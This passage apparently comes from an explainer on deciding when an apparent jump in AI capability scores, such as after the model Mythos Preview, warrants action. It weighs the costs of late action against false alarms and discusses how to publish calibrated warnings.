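More than one of these explanations can be true. Mythos Preview seems to have resulted from both a larger training run and human research, and AI's share of the acceleration grew afterwards. The observer should also calculate when the explanations will predict clearly different scores. After Mythos Preview, their predictions did not clearly differ until about the autumn, so any firm conclusion in June would have been a guess.

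How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that the jump is real, it makes sense to act when

p × cost of acting too late > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

After one alarm, when the probability of a real jump is 21%, acting is worthwhile if waiting too long would do at least 3.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. The required ratio falls to 1.6 after two independent alarms and 0.7 after three.

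The right threshold therefore depends on the action. Testing an older model again, or asking a developer when staff first used the new one, takes little effort, so a single alarm is enough. A government considering whether to delay a release should want several alarms with different weaknesses, unless the suspected ability is extremely dangerous. Waiting for more alarms is also risky, because capability keeps rising.

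As false alarms accumulate, people stop listening to warnings. With a new record about every 53 days, a test with a 38% false alarm rate would give two to three false alarms in a year with no real jumps. Observers can limit the damage by publishing the probability that a jump is real along with each warning. If they give warnings a 21% probability and about four out of five turn out to be wrong, their estimates were accurate. They can also say which result would lead them to withdraw the warning.
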